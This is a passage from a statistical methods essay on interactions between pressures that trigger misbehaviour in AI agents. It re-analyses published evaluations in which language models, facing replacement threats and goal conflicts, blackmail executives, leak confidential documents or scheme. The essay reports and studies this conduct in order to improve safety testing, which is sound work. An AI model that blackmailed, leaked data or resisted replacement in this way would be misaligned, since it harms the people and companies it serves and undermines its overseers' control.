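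They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, compared them with earlier studies, and found that failures needed only a few conditions at once. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six. Some bug reports didn't make clear which conditions mattered, so the highest counts may be too high. NIST, the US standards institute, still reports a maximum of six conditions in *Our Research Program*, now across thousands of failure reports.

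Testing all combinations of six conditions may not be enough for AI agents. The software result is about faults that take a definite number of conditions to trigger, and the failures of the agent with four pressures have no such number. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that their approach may suit software poorly if its behaviour depends on sequences of events, and the behaviour of an agent that reads, plans and calls tools over many steps depends on such sequences.

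### Counting the runs that need both conditions

The sufficient-cause model, mentioned earlier as one of the arguments for the additive scale, offers a way to study conjunctions without a cutoff. In this model, an outcome has several possible mechanisms, each a minimal set of conditions that together guarantee it. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, describes the model as addressing why an effect happens, rather than the usual counterfactual question of "what if?" VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, gave tests for whether two conditions belong to the same mechanism. Unlike earlier tests, these do not assume that each condition can affect the outcome in only one direction.

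For the email agent, imagine that every run has a fixed outcome in each of the four cells, 1 for a leak and 0 for a clean run, although the tester sees only one of them. Take the outcome with both pressures, and subtract the outcome with goal conflict alone and the outcome with the threat alone. The result is 1 if the run fails with both pressures and with neither of them alone. In every other case it is zero or negative. If the average over all runs is positive, some runs must therefore be of the first kind. That average is

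p11 − p10 − p01,

and the tester can estimate it from three cells, even though no run appears in more than one. It is also a lower bound on the share of such runs, because each of them contributes 1 and no other run contributes more than 0.

In the table with rates of 1%, 5%, 5% and 15%, the result is 15 − 5 − 5 = 5 points. At least 5% of runs fail under both pressures together but not under either one alone. This is compatible with the table's negative interaction in log-odds (−0.44). With 200 runs per cell, the standard error of this result is 3.3 points, so the test needs more data. With 1,000 runs per cell, it is 1.5 points.

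A run that counts towards those 5 points could, in principle, also fail with no pressure at all. Subtracting the baseline rate as well accounts for this possibility and still leaves a positive result, 4 points. A tester who knows that neither pressure ever prevents a leak can instead add the baseline rate, which gives 6 points, the ordinary interaction contrast in rates. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) shows that a positive interaction term in rates is enough to pass the test only when both factors satisfy this assumption, called monotonicity. It has to hold in every run, not just on average. The earlier scenarios in which a goal conflict gave the agent a reason to keep the file private would violate it.

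### Why this question belongs on the rate scale

The claim "some runs fail only with both pressures" is about a number of runs. A failure rate is the average of outcomes that are each 0 or 1, and averages preserve addition and subtraction, so an inequality that holds for every run also holds for the rates. Log-odds lack this property because a single run's outcome has log-odds of plus or minus infinity, and the log-odds of an average are not the average of anything that happens in individual runs. The test would give the same answer whatever curve connects the latent tendency to the outcome, so it doesn't assume that effects naturally add on the rate scale.

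Pooling scenarios is also less risky with this test. If p11 − p10 − p01 is positive on average over many scenarios, it must be positive in at least one of them, so pooling cannot produce a false pass. But negative results in some scenarios can cancel positive results in others, so the pooled test can miss scenarios that would pass on their own.

The derivation treats outcomes as fixed, but the same conditions on the rates suffice when an agent's output is sampled at random. *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) shows this by extending the theory to individuals whose outcomes are random. Runs must still not affect each other, as they would if successive agents shared a mailbox or a memory.

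AI testers can also run an agent through the same scenario in all four cells, whereas epidemiologists cannot observe the same person both with and without a history of smoking. Under greedy decoding, where the outcome is normally the same each time, a tester can count the scenarios that fail under both pressures together but not under either one alone. Under sampling, the tester can estimate the four failure rates for each scenario and apply the inequality to them.

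Not passing the test does little to show that no runs need both pressures to fail. VanderWeele and Robins (2006) stress in an earlier working paper, *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification*, that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the failure rates under each pressure alone add up to 100% or more, p11 − p10 − p01 cannot be positive, however many runs need both pressures.

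### Three or more conditions

For three factors, the test without monotonicity is whether

p111 − p110 − p101 − p011

is positive. The reasoning is the same as before, since the result for a single run is positive only if the run fails with all three pressures and with none of the three pairs. If no pressure ever prevents a failure, the tester can add back any two of the three single-pressure rates, which makes the test easier to pass.

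VanderWeele and Richardson point out that a positive three-factor interaction in rates meets none of these conditions, even with monotonicity. An invented set of 100 scenarios shows how. For each of the three pressures, five scenarios fail whenever that pressure is present. For each pair of pressures, another five fail whenever both are present. Five more fail under any pressure, and the remaining 65 never fail. The failure rates are then 0% with no pressure, 10% with any one, 20% with any two and 35% with all three. The three-factor contrast is 35 − 60 + 30 − 0 = +5 points, but no scenario needs all three pressures to fail. The tests give the right answer here, with −25 points in general and −5 points under monotonicity.

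VanderWeele and Richardson motivate their work with a study of bladder cancer, with 215 patients and 191 controls, in which the result depends on whether monotonicity is assumed. The three factors are smoking and two genetic variants. Compared with people who had none of the three, the odds ratio was 6.3 for people with all three, and 3.4, 2.6 and 1.3 for the three pairs. Bladder cancer is rare enough for odds ratios to approximate ratios of rates, so the first test, which does not assume monotonicity, gives 6.3 − 3.4 − 2.6 − 1.3 = −1.0, and it fails. Under monotonicity, adding back the two largest single-factor ratios (2.8 for smoking and 1.1 for one variant) gives +2.9, and the test passes. But that margin is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so the data are compatible with a mechanism that involves all three factors but are far from demonstrating one.

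### Added pressures pass the test too

The agent at the start of this section passes the three-factor test, with 60 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 57 points. So at least 57% of its runs fail under all three pressures but would not have failed under any two of them. The effects of the pressures still add exactly in log-odds.

The noisy threshold described earlier explains why. In some runs the noise is so favourable to the agent that one or two pressures can't reach the threshold, and three can. Those runs need all three pressures in a perfectly literal sense, since removing any one would have prevented the leak. Other runs need fewer. If a run's noise is the same in every cell, the agent with four pressures divides up like this:

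| Pressures needed | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| One | 1.6% |
| Two | 10.1% |
| Three | 38.1% |
| Four | 38.1% |
| Fails under no combination | 11.9% |

No cutoff gives the right order for this agent because the order varies from run to run. The table also shows how a test can miss a real effect. More than a third of the runs need all four pressures to fail, but the four-factor test compares 88% with four times 50%, so its result is strongly negative.

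Real data can also have additive log-odds and pass the two-factor test. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of oral cancer in Indian men, where the odds ratio was 9.3 for chewing tobacco, 2.6 for drinking alcohol and 24.3 for both. Multiplying the separate ratios predicts 23.7, so there is practically no interaction in log-odds. The two-factor test gives 24.3 − 9.3 − 2.6 = 12.4, so the data pass. If the association is causal, some of these men developed cancer only because they both chewed and drank.

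"The failure needs all three conditions" can mean two things. The first is that, in some runs, removing any one condition would have prevented the failure, which the sufficient-cause tests establish. The second is that the agent responds to this particular combination, and no other would cause the failure. The tests can't establish this, because an agent that only adds up pressures also passes them.

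A failure can require two conditions at once without any mechanism that detects the combination. VanderWeele and Richardson describe a case with two proteins, either of which blocks a trait, and two genetic variants, each of which stops the production of one protein. The trait appears only when both variants are present, but nothing in the cell detects the pair. An agent could work like this if a goal conflict disabled one reason for refusing and a threat disabled another. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that several mechanisms are often compatible with the same counterfactual effect, and regards the sufficient-cause model as more useful for concepts than for inference. That seems too pessimistic about the tests, which do allow an inference about runs, but it is right that they don't identify the mechanism behind those runs.

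### What the existing cells can already rule out

Before running new experiments, a tester can use existing data to check the simplest form of the claim that a failure needs several conditions at once. Under this pure conjunction, the failure rate is high when all the conditions are present and the same for every other combination. Berrington de González and Cox compare a model of this kind, which geneticists use, with the model without an interaction. Neither model is a special case of the other, so they recommend testing the data against each one separately. The data may be consistent with one, both or neither.

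With 200 runs per cell, the 1/5/5/15 table has 2, 10, 10 and 30 failures. A test of whether the first three cells have equal rates gives a p-value of 0.049, which is weak evidence against a pure conjunction. The data are consistent with additive log-odds, since the contrast of −0.44 is only half its standard error. With three pressures, the few failures in the middle of the table are the informative ones, so they are worth reading carefully even though they are easy to dismiss as grader error. If the seven cells other than the last had equal failure rates, and the agent at the start of this section produced six failures among them, all six would occur under two pressures only 0.6% of the time.

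Rejecting a pure conjunction doesn't rule out a mixed one, in which the agent responds specially to the full combination and the pressures also have small effects of their own. To tell the accounts apart, the tester has to change something other than which pressures are present.

### Experiments that separate the two accounts

Compare the additive agent with an agent whose log-odds stay at −14.6 unless all three pressures are present, when they rise to 0.4. The two have the same failure rate in the last cell and nearly the same rates everywhere else. They respond very differently to four further experiments:

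| Experiment | Pressures add | All three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two pressures, one of them at double strength | 60% | near 0% |
| Two pressures, baseline log-odds raised by 5 | 60% | 0.007% |
| Log-odds of a leak with 0, 1, 2 and 3 pressures | −14.6, −9.6, −4.6, 0.4 | −14.6, −14.6, −14.6, 0.4 |
| Several strengths of each pressure | rate depends on the total | rate stays at the floor if any pressure is absent |

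The first experiment, substitution, tests whether more of one pressure can replace another that is missing. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) uses oxygen, matches and fire to discuss the difference between causes and enablers. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, and extra oxygen can't replace the match. On a scale, by contrast, a heavier weight can make up for a missing one. For the email agent, the tester leaves out the deadline and makes the threat stronger, for example by changing "management is considering a replacement" to "management has approved the replacement". If the stronger threat adds 10 instead of 5, the additive agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 60%, and 20 runs are enough to see it. Even a threat that adds 7.5 would raise the rate to 11%.

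This experiment can mislead in three ways. First, a stronger message may contain the missing condition. "You will be replaced within the hour" is a stronger threat, but it is also a deadline, so a high failure rate would not show that a stronger threat can substitute for a deadline. Second, if the rate doesn't rise, the new message may not be any stronger for this model. The tester needs separate evidence that it is, such as a higher failure rate when the other two pressures are present. Third, the effect of a threat can level off. If the original threat and the deadline each add 5, but no threat can add more than 6, a stronger threat can't make up for a missing deadline, even if the two effects add perfectly.

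Partial substitution points to another explanation, the chain of steps described earlier, in which goal conflict makes the agent more likely to think of leaking the file and the threat makes it more likely to follow through. Without a goal conflict, the agent thinks of leaking in 10% of runs, so even a threat that made it follow through every time it thought of leaking would raise the failure rate only from 5% to 10%.

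**More levels.** Varying the strength of both factors makes the pattern easier to read. Suppose each unit of goal conflict or threat adds 2 to log-odds that start at −6, and compare the cells that contain three units in total:

| Units of goal conflict + units of threat | 3 + 0 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressures add | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both needed | 0.25% | 50% | 50% | 0.25% |

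The pressure in real messages doesn't come in equal units, so the tester shouldn't expect the four rates to be identical. The useful comparison is between messages that apply only one pressure and messages that mix the two. If the failure rate stays at the floor however strong one pressure gets alone, but jumps when a little of the other is added, that is evidence against the additive account. With three or more levels of each factor, the tester can also apply the rank-order tests.

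When factors have measured strengths and a straight-line model fits badly, Berrington de González and Cox say it is often sensible to include the squares of both strengths in the regression, along with their product. If the regression includes only the product, a curve in the effect of one factor may look like an interaction. A squared term can't be estimated from only two levels of a factor, which is another reason to include a third. Berrington de González and Cox also suggest that different coordinates may be easier to interpret. For an agent that adds up pressures, the obvious coordinate is the total pressure.

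**A shifted baseline.** The tester can also change the agent's baseline tendency to leak, for example by using a less cautious system prompt or a more tempting file. If the pressures add, the order changes with the baseline. Raising the baseline log-odds by 5 makes two pressures enough for a 60% failure rate, and raising them by 10 makes one enough. Lowering them by 5 leaves a failure rate of 1% with all three pressures, so the agent seems to need a fourth. If the failure really needs all three pressures, the order stays at three whatever the baseline.

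It is best to raise the baseline until the agent fails in about 5% of runs without any pressure. One pressure would then take the additive agent to 89%, while the agent that needs all three conditions would stay at 5% with one or two. Raising the baseline also answers the objection that equal rates near zero, as in the original data, reveal little about the latent tendency. Equal rates of 5% in seven cells, with a jump in the eighth, would be strong evidence that the failure needs all three conditions at once. The change that raises the baseline must not itself supply one of those conditions, as a system prompt that stresses urgency would.

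With access to the model's internal scores, the tester can measure how close the agent comes to leaking, even under combinations of pressures where it never leaks. The margin in favour of leaking should rise with each pressure if their effects add, but only with the last one if the failure needs all three. The scale affects whether the margin changes in equal steps, but not whether it changes at all. Jaipersaud and Creager's nearly additive formula for the log-odds of harm is a result of this type, although it concerns the importance of a goal and the severity of a harm, not pressures that are present or absent.

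A rising margin is weaker evidence than a flat one, because a threat might make every token about files more likely, including the one that starts a leak, without bringing the agent any closer to deciding to leak. Testers can guard against this by combining the score with a substitution experiment. If a tester predicts from the margins that doubling the threat will make up for removing the deadline, they can run the full agent with both changes to check.

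### How each account changes the testing

If no pressure blocks the failure, a tester can start with every pressure switched on, which will expose both kinds of agent, and then remove pressures one at a time. Suppose there are ten, and the failure needs a particular three. Removing any of the other seven leaves the rate at 60%, and removing any of the three drops it to the floor, so 11 cells are enough to identify the conjunction. If instead all ten pressures add 5 each, removing one has no visible effect, because the remaining nine are far more than enough. The tester has to keep removing pressures until the rate begins to fall, and will then find that it hardly matters which ones are left.

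Software testing methods work well for the first agent. Where one pressure may block another's effect, the tester can use a set of configurations that covers every combination of three settings. Kuhn and colleagues estimate the size of such a set as the number of levels raised to the power of the number of conditions in each combination, multiplied by as much as two or three in practice. For ten on-off pressures and combinations of three, that is two or three times 8, or 16 to 24 configurations. The same search would mislead a tester studying the second agent. Ten pressures contain 120 sets of three, and each set alone produces a failure rate of 60%, so a tester looking for minimal combinations would report 120 separate faults where there is one threshold.

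The remedies differ too. If the failure needs all three conditions at once, a filter that reliably removes one of them is a lasting fix. If the pressures add in log-odds, the same filter lowers the failure rate from 60% to 1%, but a new pressure that nobody tested for, such as an angry customer or an unusually valuable file, could add back the 5 units of log-odds that the filter removed. A company that can't tell which agent it has should prefer a safeguard that makes leaking less likely under all conditions. Lowering the log-odds by 5 everywhere cuts the failure rate under all three pressures from 60% to 1% in both agents, and it still helps against untested pressures.

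## Re-analysing two published studies of misbehaving agents

The invented email agent resembles the language models tested in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. These models read a company's email and learn from it that the company is about to replace or restrict them. They can respond by blackmailing an executive, leaking confidential documents or cancelling an emergency alert. Järviniemi and colleagues adapted these tests for their own study. They write that the original examined both goal conflict and threats, and that their own results agree with it in showing that both factors increase misbehaviour, but this doesn't settle whether the two interact.

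Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, reran the tests on six models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They used four variants for each kind of misbehaviour and ran each variant 25 times. Three variants combined a threat of replacement with an explicit goal, a latent goal or no goal, and the fourth combined a threat of restriction with an explicit goal. The figures below describe these six models, not the ones Lynch and colleagues tested.

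### The cell without a threat

Under a threat of replacement, Llama-3.1-70B leaked documents in none of its 25 runs without a goal and in 20 of 25 with an explicit one. The rerun can't show whether the leak needs both a goal and a threat, because every variant contains a threat and so no cell has a goal alone. If the leak rate in that cell were also 80%, the threat would make no difference, whereas if it were zero, the leak would appear to need both. Even assuming that the model never leaks with neither a goal nor a threat, the interaction contrast could be anywhere from −20 to +80 percentage points, and nobody could tell whether rescaling would remove it.

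The restriction variant can't serve as a no-threat comparison, because restriction is also a threat. Llama-3.1-70B also leaked in 20 of 25 runs of that variant. The kind of threat made no visible difference, but threats in general could still have a large effect or none.

The rerun can still rule out some claims. Qwen3.5-27B blackmailed the executive in 16 of 25 runs without a goal and in 19 of 25 with an explicit goal, so its blackmail doesn't require a goal in the prompt. It leaked in 1 of 25 runs without a goal and in 24 of 25 with one. A general claim about what "misbehaviour" requires would therefore be wrong for at least one of blackmail and leaking. Four of the other models never blackmailed anyone in 100 runs across the four variants, so their blackmail results contain no information about interactions.

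### Three models, three kinds of interaction

Lasnier and colleagues also varied how much the model trusted what it was told. They trained vectors on 1,800 conversations, each with one response that trusted the user and one that did not, and added the vectors to the model's internal activations wherever it processed a user's message or a tool's output. They ran every variant at five strengths from −2 to +2, where positive strengths make the model rely more on claims it can't check. This gives a complete two-by-two table for the goal and trust steering, with a threat of replacement in every cell.

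| Leaks in 25 runs | Neither | Explicit goal | Steering at +2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 19 | 18 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 11 | 21 | 21 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0 | 5 | 25 | 21 |

The intervals for rates in the next table combine the intervals that Lasnier and colleagues give for each cell. Those per-cell intervals remain usable when a cell has 0 or 25 leaks.

| | Contrast in rates (95% interval) | Contrast in log-odds (95% interval) | Removable? |
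|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −44 points (−67 to −12) | undefined | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −32 points (−61 to +1) | −1.75 (−3.84 to +0.34) | unclear, because of a tie |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −36 points (−63 to −12) | undefined | no, if the order is right |

The three contrasts in rates are similar, but they support different conclusions.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the goal and the steering each raise the leak rate whether or not the other is present, so some rescaling removes the interaction. Log-odds may well be that rescaling. If the effects add in log-odds, the first three cells predict a leak rate of 99.5% for the fourth, and an agent with that rate would leak in all 25 runs in 88% of experiments. The log-odds contrast can't test this because one cell is saturated, which makes even the contrast's sign depend on the constant added to each count. Adding 0.5 gives −0.86, and adding 0.05 gives +1.00.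 An analyst can therefore report antagonism in rates for this model but can't draw conclusions about the latent tendency.

Llama-3.1-8B leaked in some but not all runs in every condition, so both contrasts are defined, and both intervals just include zero. With steering, it leaked in 21 of 25 runs with the goal and 21 of 25 without it. Twenty-five runs per condition can't show whether the true rates are exactly equal, so this is a borderline interaction in the sense of Wagenmakers and colleagues.

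OLMo-3.1-32B shows a crossover. The goal raises the number of leaks from 0 to 5 without steering and lowers it from 25 to 21 with steering. If those directions are real, the interaction is negative on every increasing scale. But the evidence for them is weak. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p-values of 0.05 for the increase and 0.11 for the decrease. Doubling the runs to 50 in each of these four cells could settle the question, because both p-values would be below 0.01 if the rates stayed the same.

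The choice of levels matters as much as the scale. Using a steering strength of +1 instead of +2 changes the contrast in rates from −44 to +24 points for Qwen3.5-9B and from −36 to +20 points for OLMo-3.1-32B, while for Llama-3.1-8B it stays at −32. This is partly because Qwen3.5-9B and OLMo-3.1-32B hardly respond to the weaker steering when they have no goal. The rate also doesn't always move in one direction as steering increases. With an explicit goal and a threat of replacement, Qwen3.5-27B's blackmail rate rises from 8% at −2 to 92% at +1, then falls to 48% at +2. Comparing two levels picked after seeing all five, as in this example, illustrates the method but doesn't establish a finding about the models.

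Each variant is also a single prompt. More runs would estimate that prompt's leak rate more precisely, but would not show whether a differently worded goal or threat has the same effect.

### Twelve factors added together

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 environments, three adapted from Lynch and colleagues, and varied 12 factors in them. Six factors are "strategic", meaning they affect whether misbehaviour would serve the agent's goals: whether it has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with what people want, whether it faces a threat, whether anyone reviews its actions, whether the misbehaviour would work, and whether its reasoning is private. The other six include instructions to avoid misaligned actions, instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant text, and the date. For each run, they chose a value for every factor at random. They collected 628,653 runs from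 23 models, and a language model judge classified 132,669 of them (21%) as unsanctioned behaviour.

Goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against misalignment and instructions about independence had the largest effects. Whether the misbehaviour would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the models' misbehaviour, but they caution that the models may not have noticed this factor, because its wording was often subtle.

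Their main question was how much of the behaviour the strategic factors explain. They fitted four regressions, using the strategic factors, the other factors, all 12 and none, and compared how well each predicted the data. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all 12 by 100. Adding the strategic factors then improves the fit by 60 if they come first and by 50 if they come last. The average is 55 of the 100 units, so the strategic share is 55%. In the real data the share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. The regressions include only additive effects, so they have no term for a failure that needs a strategic and a non-strategic condition together.

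Järviniemi and colleagues tested almost no interactions. In an appendix, they report one exploratory check of whether the success of the misbehaviour matters more when the agent has a goal, when nobody reviews its actions, or under particular reasoning instructions. They found nothing significant. They did not test the interaction between goal conflict and threat, and they give three reasons for not testing more interactions: estimates of interactions are less certain, many would average out across models and environments, and interactions are probably smaller than main effects.

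The first reason is weaker for the larger samples. In one of the leaking environments, Claude Opus 4 took the unsanctioned action in 840 of 1,918 runs. Judging by how often each factor value came up, about 120 of the 1,918 runs had neither goal conflict nor threat, 360 had only the conflict, 240 had only a threat of replacement and 719 had both. The rest had a milder threat or one aimed at another AI. If the rates in these cells are similar, the standard error of the log-odds contrast is about 0.26, compared with about 0.8 for 25 runs per cell. An interaction of 0.5 would therefore be about twice its standard error. Because interactions may average out across environments, it is better to estimate them separately in each one than to leave them out.

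Järviniemi and colleagues have released their transcripts, so other researchers can re-analyse them. The environments adapted from Lynch and colleagues include runs with a goal conflict but no threat, the combination missing from the rerun by Lasnier and colleagues. Goal conflict and threat both vary in six of the 11 environments. A re-analysis should start with those six and keep the other ten factors in the regression, because averaging over them can create an interaction in log-odds.

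### Forecasting combinations from added effects

The 12 factors have about 7.4 million combinations of values. An additive regression can forecast the failure rate for all of them, including the millions that nobody ran, from only 41 effects and a baseline. These forecasts are useful for deciding which combinations to test next, but they can't be evidence about interactions in log-odds, because the regression has no interaction terms.

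The forecasts can't be evidence about interactions in rates either, because any interaction in the forecast rates, including synergy, comes from the assumed curve and the baseline, as in the earlier examples of compression.

A better test is how much the additive model misses. Järviniemi and colleagues checked this for a few combinations of model and environment. They ran some of their prompts 30 times each to estimate how well someone who knew every prompt's true failure rate could predict the behaviour. On average, a regression that added environment-specific features to the 12 factors captured about half of what was predictable. The 12 factors alone often captured much less.

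Interactions could account for some of the unexplained half, but so could other factors. In one case, Järviniemi and colleagues attribute the poor fit to a random choice of which transcripts the agent had to review, which neither regression recorded. Fitting the wrong curve would also leave some of the behaviour unexplained. To separate these explanations, an analyst could add product terms and check whether they improve predictions for prompts left out of the fit.

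### What pooling over environments does

When Järviniemi and colleagues combine models and environments, they give each model-environment pair its own baseline but estimate a single effect for each factor. The separate baselines prevent the pooling error described earlier, but they don't account for a factor having different effects in different environments.

The pooled results suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict, especially the Claude 4.5 models. Much of this effect comes from one environment, where a user asks the agent to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The agent counts as misbehaving if it doesn't send the email. Without a goal conflict, the Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to send it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 1,326 of 2,498 runs overall. About three-quarters of the runs had a goal conflict, so its failure rate in those runs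 must have been around 71%. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this environment and three others where the misbehaviour was debatable, the effects of goal conflict and goal instructions became much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

The effect of goal conflict therefore depends heavily on the environment, and the pooled model has no term for this interaction. The explanation may be harmless, since the transcripts show that in many of these "failures" the model asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

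Separate regressions for each of the 253 model-environment pairs give some idea of how much effects vary. Clear effects of goal instructions or goal conflict were in the expected direction 92% of the time. Some of the remaining 8% are probably due to chance. Any real reversals are crossover interactions with the model or the environment, which no rescaling can remove. The effects of threats were less consistent.

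Pooling also hides how unevenly the failures are spread. In 74 of the 253 pairs, the judge found no unsanctioned behaviour. All 678 of GPT-5's failures came from a single environment, so a statement about how GPT-5 responds to any factor applies only to that environment. In a footnote, Järviniemi and colleagues describe a better approach, in which each model has its own sensitivity to a factor and its sensitivity in each environment varies around that value. They estimate that this approach would need many more environments to give precise results.

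### How tuning the prompts can create a conjunction

Models rarely misbehave in the first draft of a test, which was a problem for both studies. Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their environments for this reason, note that Lynch and colleagues list similar changes, and warn that this can lead to circular analysis. If researchers revise a scenario that contains a threat until the agent misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the failure rate will tend to fall even if the threat has no effect, because they kept wording that, partly by chance, produced misbehavior when the threat was present.

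The same argument applies even more strongly to combinations of conditions. Suppose researchers tune the wording only in the cell with both a goal conflict and a threat. The selection raises that cell's rate but not the other three, so the agent will seem to need both conditions to misbehave. Checking the order of the cells' rates does not rule out this bias, because the selection changes the measured rates before any rescaling.

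To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They still oversampled the conditions they expected to cause misbehaviour, including goal conflict in 75% of runs, and they acknowledge that this leaves some bias. A stricter method is to finalise the wording on one set of scenarios and estimate the interaction on new ones.

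The two designs work best in sequence. Varying many factors at random, as in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, can show which pairs of factors are worth studying further and how much their effects vary between environments. A small, complete table like the one for trust steering can then establish the order of the cells, if each cell has a few hundred runs and the goal and the threat are each worded in several ways.

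### What a report should contain

Reporting on two scales is rare even in medicine. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* reviewed randomised trials that looked for groups of patients in whom a treatment works differently. Of 41 articles that used nonlinear models such as logistic regression, 39 reported these differences only on a relative scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* recommends a layout that gives the separate and joint effects of two exposures, so that readers can evaluate different types of interaction for themselves. A report on AI agents can follow the same principle by including:

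- The number of failures and the number of runs in every cell, with empty cells and untested combinations marked. If there are too many cells to print, a table for each pair of factors in the claim and a public file with the rest will do.
- The scale chosen for the main claim, the reason for it, and the date of the plan that fixed it. The plan should also name the levels that the analysis will compare.
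- The interaction contrast in rates and in log-odds, each with an interval. If several runs share a scenario, the intervals should allow for that, as *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* does by grouping answers to the same question.
- Whether any increasing rescaling would remove the interaction, and which comparisons between cells are too close to call.
- The lowest and highest rates that the scoring allows, with error rates for the judge in each cell.
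- How the researchers chose or revised the prompts, and in which cells they tested the revisions.
- A conclusion that names the models, the scenarios and the scale.

A report that gives only ratios can still include a measure on the additive scale. *Synergy and Attenuation of Work-Related Factors in Musculoskeletal Disorders*, a study of Korean workers, tests product terms in logistic regressions and also calculates the relative excess risk due to interaction,

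RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1,

where each RR is the rate in a cell divided by the baseline rate. This is the interaction contrast in rates divided by the baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 7 − 3.67 − 7 + 1 = −2.67, or −32 points divided by 12. It has no value when the baseline cell is empty, as it is for OLMo-3.1-32B.

Thomson, who built a tool called Prism for research on AI evaluations, reports a flaw in the scorers that come with the Agentic Misalignment tests, so a rerun should state which scorer it used. The definition of unsanctioned behaviour can also give a misleading picture of what a model did. In one transcript published by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognises that it is in a test and declines to take part, but the run counts as unsanctioned behaviour because the model did not pass on a security alert.

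### Correcting an overclaim

SchemeArena, the benchmark described at the start, tests agents with and without a long-term goal, and with and without pressure. Ruan and colleagues measured scheming in 22% to 32% of runs when neither was present, depending on the model. Pressure alone added between 2.0 and 8.5 percentage points. A goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models for which they quote a figure, and adding pressure to the goal produced "little further increase". They conclude: "Pressure mainly amplifies an already activated objective."

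If pressure amplified the goal's effect, it would increase the scheming rate more with a goal than without one. The reported results show no sign of this in percentage points. In log-odds, the answer depends on the exact rates. For example, if pressure raised scheming from 25% to 30% without a goal, the same increase in log-odds would raise it from 80% to 83.7% with a goal. Pressure would have to raise it above 83.7% to count as amplification in log-odds.

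Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when given a goal and a light hint, which may exaggerate the effect of the goal. It is also unknown how often their judge flags clean runs. Against human labels, they report accuracy of 83.03%, precision of 83.03% (the share of flagged runs that were real cases) and no missed cases. These figures are consistent only if the judge flagged every clean run in that comparison. The validation therefore gives no evidence that the judge can recognise a clean run, and some of the scheming measured without goal or pressure may be false alarms.

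A corrected version would be: "In scenarios selected because agents schemed in them when given a goal, pressure raised the share of runs flagged as scheming by 2.0 to 8.5 percentage points when the agent had no stated goal, but by little when it had one. We therefore found no sign, on the percentage-point scale, that pressure amplifies the effect of a goal."
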